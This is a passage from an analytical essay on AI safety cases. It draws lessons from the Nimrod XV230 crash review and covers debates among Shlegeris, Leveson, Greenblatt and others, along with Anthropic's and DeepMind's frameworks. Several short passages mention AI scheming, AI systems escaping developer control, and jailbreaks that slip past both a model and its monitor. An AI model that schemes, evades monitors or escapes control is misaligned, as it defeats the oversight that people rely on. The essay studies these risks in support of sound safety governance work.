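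This is more orderly than a list of red lines, but it gets no closer to 10⁻⁷. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training of this kind cut scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Their example also weakens their criticism of the precedent, because it uses several techniques from other industries.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety engineering is the right field to borrow from. In a 2024 post on *Buck's Shortform*, written before the paper appeared, he argued that safety engineers mostly manage complexity, whereas the AI risks that companies want to address with safety cases are adversarial, because a person or the AI itself may be trying to cause the harm. An adversary can look for situations that the testers missed. The 3/n calculation assumes that p stays the same from year to year, but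 one person who finds a new jailbreak can change p overnight. Safety engineers have noticed this difficulty too. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, and that moving from one to the other has practical problems.

Adam Scholl replied to Shlegeris that researchers had failed to stop AI systems from becoming adversaries because they lacked skill, not because of anything inherent to the field. Shlegeris conceded that he had assumed AI systems must be analysed as adversaries. This concession covers only half of his point, because human attackers will remain however well-behaved the models become. A commenter called Orpheus16 argued that requiring developers to show that risk is acceptable would reward safety research and restrain competition between companies, and that developers could adapt the method. Shlegeris answered that industries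 with dangerous adversaries don't generally work this way, so supporters can't call it standard practice. Richard Ngo raised the worry about regulatory capture.

William_S doubted that an AI safety case would ever be as reliable as the calculations that the first atomic test would not ignite the atmosphere. Even there, he thought most of the risk came from a possible mistake in the calculations. As an invented example, suppose a safety case puts the yearly risk at 10⁻⁸, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is wrong and the true risk is 10⁻⁴. The overall risk is then about 10⁻⁶, ten times the sketch's limit, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake.

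Seth Herd's reply is the closest to the position of Buhl and colleagues. He thought safety cases were the right model, even though a good one for a highly capable agent would be extremely hard to write. He thought companies could get used to writing them for harmless models, but would later find they couldn't write one for a dangerous model without real progress in safety research, which was the point. Shlegeris guessed that companies wouldn't wait, because of competition between them and between countries. Elsewhere on the same page, he says the standard people usually have in mind for safety cases is a less than 1% chance that a company's AI systems escape its control in the first year. A company that met this standard would satisfy the 2024 sketch only if fewer than one escape in 100,000 led to a thousand deaths.

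Khlaaf and Myers West make the more political objection that AI developers use the vocabulary of safety engineering, which suggests that they meet military and nuclear standards, while loosening the thresholds behind it. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, described a target for safeguards "based on a safety case". Traditionally, the threshold comes first, and the safety case shows that the system meets it. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should estimate the risks and leave others to decide which ones are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West also complain that AI companies promise to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without defining or quantifying it.

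These critics object to the companies' frameworks and the military use of AI, and some of their criticism does not apply to the 2024 paper. "Safety Cases for Frontier AI" gives a strict threshold as an illustration and expects regulators to set objectives in most cases. But where no regulator has set them, a developer that writes a safety case will choose its own objectives. Unless a reviewer insists, it can also pick a capability threshold without working out how much risk a model just below that threshold would pose. A government could prevent this by setting a risk limit itself. If it chose a limit anywhere near 10⁻⁷, it would have to accept that no developer can currently show that a highly capable model meets it.

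## Reviewing the case and keeping it up to date

Buhl and colleagues call it a core lesson from other industries that errors and confirmation bias can seriously distort a safety case if no capable reviewer checks it. Confirmation bias here means looking for evidence that the system is safe because one already believes it is. They suspect that AI will make the problem worse, because the technology is new and complex and reviewers will have to rely more on their own judgement. They cite the official review of the Nimrod crash, among other works, for the lesson.

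### How the Nimrod safety case failed

On 2 September 2006, the RAF patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), whose executive summary appears in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a very hot duct in the fuselage. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, replied that nobody would ever finally determine the cause, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre in *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is a fair point about the source of the fuel, but Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited it, and fuel near the duct was dangerous however it got there.

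The safety case should have caught this. BAE wrote the first two phases and a project team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the third. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, H73, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.

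The ministry's project team and the independent adviser, a defence company called QinetiQ, could both have noticed. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully before signing off the work. It then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ sent a badly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the case, and very few of them knew it existed.

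The Nimrod safety case had a writer, a separate customer who was supposed to check the work, and an independent adviser. This arrangement is close to what people now recommend for AI, but it failed because the people responsible for checking the work didn't do so.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence of safety. Even if none of those years had produced a fire of this kind, the 3/n calculation would only put the fleet's yearly chance of one below about 10%, and the permanent refuelling equipment had been in place for only about half that time.

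The MOD (2009) responded by creating a Military Aviation Authority, which was to include an independent body to audit air safety.

### The trouble with asking for proof of safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will focus on evidence that it is, and will interpret ambiguous evidence as further support. If their job were to show that the system is unsafe, they would find different evidence. She recommends giving engineers that job instead, so that they look for ways the system could cause an accident and then change the design to eliminate them.

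Her argument draws on psychology and on accidents such as the Nimrod crash. An experiment that gave two groups of engineers the same system and opposite instructions would strengthen it. Anyone who follows her remedy and looks hard for dangers in a frontier AI model will find some. Somebody must still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is the question a safety case is supposed to answer.

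Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, is more favourable to safety cases but thinks they need to be part of a wider regulatory regime. In *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012), he lists five features of a working regime: a framework for managing risk, a requirement to make the case to a regulator, a competent and independent regulator, workforce involvement, and a general duty on the operator to control risks.

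Buhl and colleagues carry over risk management from these industries and discuss competent reviewers at length. They treat the regulator as optional, since a company could use safety cases purely for its own decisions. They mostly assume a general legal duty to manage risk, because a regulator would use safety cases to check whether developers had met it. They leave out workforce involvement.

This is a strange omission, since offshore operators must involve their workforce and the Nimrod shows what can happen when the workforce is left out. At an AI company, the people who train the models, run the monitoring and handle misuse reports would be the equivalent of the Nimrod's ground crew. They would know, for example, whether anyone reads the alerts that the safety case relies on.

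### Who should review an AI safety case

Buhl and colleagues want different teams within a company to write, review and stress-test the safety case. They acknowledge that an ethics board is a more independent reviewer than an internal safety team, but has less time and less hands-on experience with the models.

For regulation, "Safety Cases for Frontier AI" calls for a public body that can store confidential safety cases securely, demand further information and get access to the model. The body would need experts in both AI and risk assessment, and might have to pay them more than public bodies usually do. Its reviewers would check whether the claims together justify the conclusion, and would repeat some of the developer's tests. Companies might be able to appeal against its decisions.

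Outside organisations could supply evidence, answer a specific question for the reviewer, or review the whole case. QinetiQ showed that an outside reviewer can be useless. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contract terms that stop a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor. It also calls for alternatives to companies paying their own auditors. Markus Anderljung co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 one. Some of the other authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the proposal as well as expertise.

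Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. BAE's silence about the open hazards shows why deception matters, but the Nimrod's reviewers could probably have caught the problem just by reading the reports.

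### The rival "risk case"

Buhl and colleagues also suggest that a third party could give a regulator a "risk case" that argues against the developer's safety case, an idea they take from the earlier paper by Clymer and others. Someone would then have the job that Leveson recommends, and the developer would still have the burden of proof.

Feakins and colleagues at York, who think AI has borrowed too little from safety engineering, object that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities have already reviewed and rejected risk cases. They add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

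They are right about the origin, but the origin weakens their objection. Haddon-Cave wanted a single short "Risk Case" for each type of aircraft. The regulator would own it, the armed services would help to write it in-house, and front-line staff would have a major role. He defined it as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". Its purpose is still to confirm that risks are managed, and it gives nobody the job of arguing that the aircraft is dangerous.

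It is also unclear how much the ministry rejected. In a statement headed *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, and mentioned a new approach to safety cases among them. The new name was evidently not in use in 2019, when the Military Aviation Authority's manual was still about "air system safety cases". Rejecting Haddon-Cave's document wouldn't have taught the ministry anything about a rival one written by outsiders. But neither Buhl and colleagues nor Feakins and colleagues offers evidence on whether a rival document catches more mistakes, so a regulator would have to try one to find out.

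### After release

Even a thorough review can go out of date, so Buhl and colleagues want developers to keep revising the safety case after release, both at regular intervals and after important events such as a newly discovered jailbreak or a significant upgrade to the model. The case can also have an expiry date, for instance two years after approval. Between revisions, the developer should track measurements that bear on particular claims.

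Suppose a safety case assumes that the model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, but monitoring after release finds that it refuses only 97%. The failure rate is three times what the case assumed, so a risk estimate proportional to it should triple. But the developer can only count the failures it notices, and a jailbreak that disguises a request well enough to get past the model may also get past the monitor.

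Accidents and near misses can also show that a case is wrong. In November 2004, during work on the Nimrod safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on Nimrod XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". Under the 2024 proposal, an event like this would be an obvious trigger for a review, but only if someone connected it with the right hazard in the safety case.

Brundage and colleagues are stricter about when findings expire. They warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want its findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. They propose periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as company governance, and automated monitoring for the model itself.

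The sketch in the 2024 paper requires a new safety case once improvements exceed the original allowance, but it doesn't settle whether the developer must withdraw the model in the meantime. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, though customers who depend on it will object. Because it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, an expiry date on a safety case is much less useful for an openly released model, and the original review should be correspondingly harder to pass.

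### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that companies should publish risk reports instead of making safety cases the focus of their transparency. A risk report would gather the important evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk at a company, including security incidents, examples of models misbehaving, broken commitments and interviews with staff. It would also include the areas where there was too little evidence to rule a risk out, but it wouldn't have to conclude how large the risk was.

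Like Leveson, Greenblatt worries about how making a safety case affects the people who do it. He expects researchers who must argue that a model is safe to think less clearly about whether it is. The pressure on them would be worse because the company would probably carry on even without a good case, and would want the document to make it look good. He also doubts that companies will write serious safety cases about the risks that worry him most. If they don't, outsiders will learn more from the underlying evidence.

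He raises the obvious objection himself, that companies would no longer bear the burden of proof. Evidence about AI risk will probably be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for bad news or keep it to themselves. Under a safety case regime, sparse evidence means the company has failed to show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to pause. With a risk report, the same evidence may sound like a reason to carry on, since nobody has shown the model is dangerous.

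Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers. But he expects that emphasising safety cases would in practice produce bad ones, and that pointing out their flaws wouldn't lead to strong action. He wants companies to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. They could also include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already gathers evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing what their field calls "paper safety". They are defending the ideal safety case, but Greenblatt's prediction is about the ones companies will actually write.

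If a regulator can block a release, a bad safety case has consequences, and removing the company's burden of proof would be a real loss. But if the company makes the decision itself, Greenblatt's argument is persuasive, because a candid list of problems is more useful to outsiders than a polished defense of something the company was going to do anyway.

### What the companies do now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has required reports similar to Greenblatt's risk reports since version 3.0 took effect in February. The company must publish one every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Unlike Greenblatt's, each report must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated officer normally approve the report and decide what to do next,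 so the company can report a high risk and still go ahead.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were closer to a safety case. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had promised to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 dropped that promise, along with an implied commitment to pause if risks became unacceptable. Anthropic now recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety at certain levels of capability, but it binds itself to do so only in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to think that openness about this was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

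Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review and must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Williams and Freund thought the original trigger was too narrow and that Anthropic would be assessing its own work in the meantime.

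Anthropic's own experts draft the report, so it could be too reassuring, as a safety case can. The company may redact the public version to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons, but it must note each redaction. At least 200 employees receive the full version, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously.

Ideally, Greenblatt would have an outside group with no conflicts of interest write the report. The group would work inside the company with the same access as an employee, but outside the management structure. Outside experts would also comment publicly on the report and on whether its redactions hid important evidence of risk, and the company could respond to their concerns before publication. The group writing the report could learn far more than a reader of the public version, but commenting on a risk wouldn't give it the power to stop a release.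 Greenblatt suggests that a government could require both the reports and their outside review.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) stayed closer to the 2024 proposal. It required a governance body within the company to judge the safety case adequate before general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level. The company would update the case after release.

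### How to recognise a weak review

Outsiders usually can't repeat a review, but they can check what the reviewer examined. Haddon-Cave found twelve common shortcomings in military safety cases, including audits of the process instead of the substance. A former railway inspector made the same complaint at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, testifying that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures. This is useful, but a clean result is not evidence that its models are safe.

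A weak review may also give trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, a fault Haddon-Cave criticized in safety cases. A good reviewer of an AI safety case would pick out the few claims that matter most, such as the claim that a monitor catches nearly all attempts at misuse, and explain how far the evidence supports each. The reviewer would also list any hazards that remain open, as some did in BAE's safety case.

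If the reviewer asked for no changes, repeated no tests and disagreed with nothing, the safety case may have been excellent, but more likely nobody read it closely. It also matters who paid the reviewer, what the company withheld, and whether the people who run the system every day had a say. The date of the review matters too, because a safety case becomes what the safety engineer Tim Kelly calls "shelf-ware" if the developer has upgraded the model several times since then and nobody has revisited the case.
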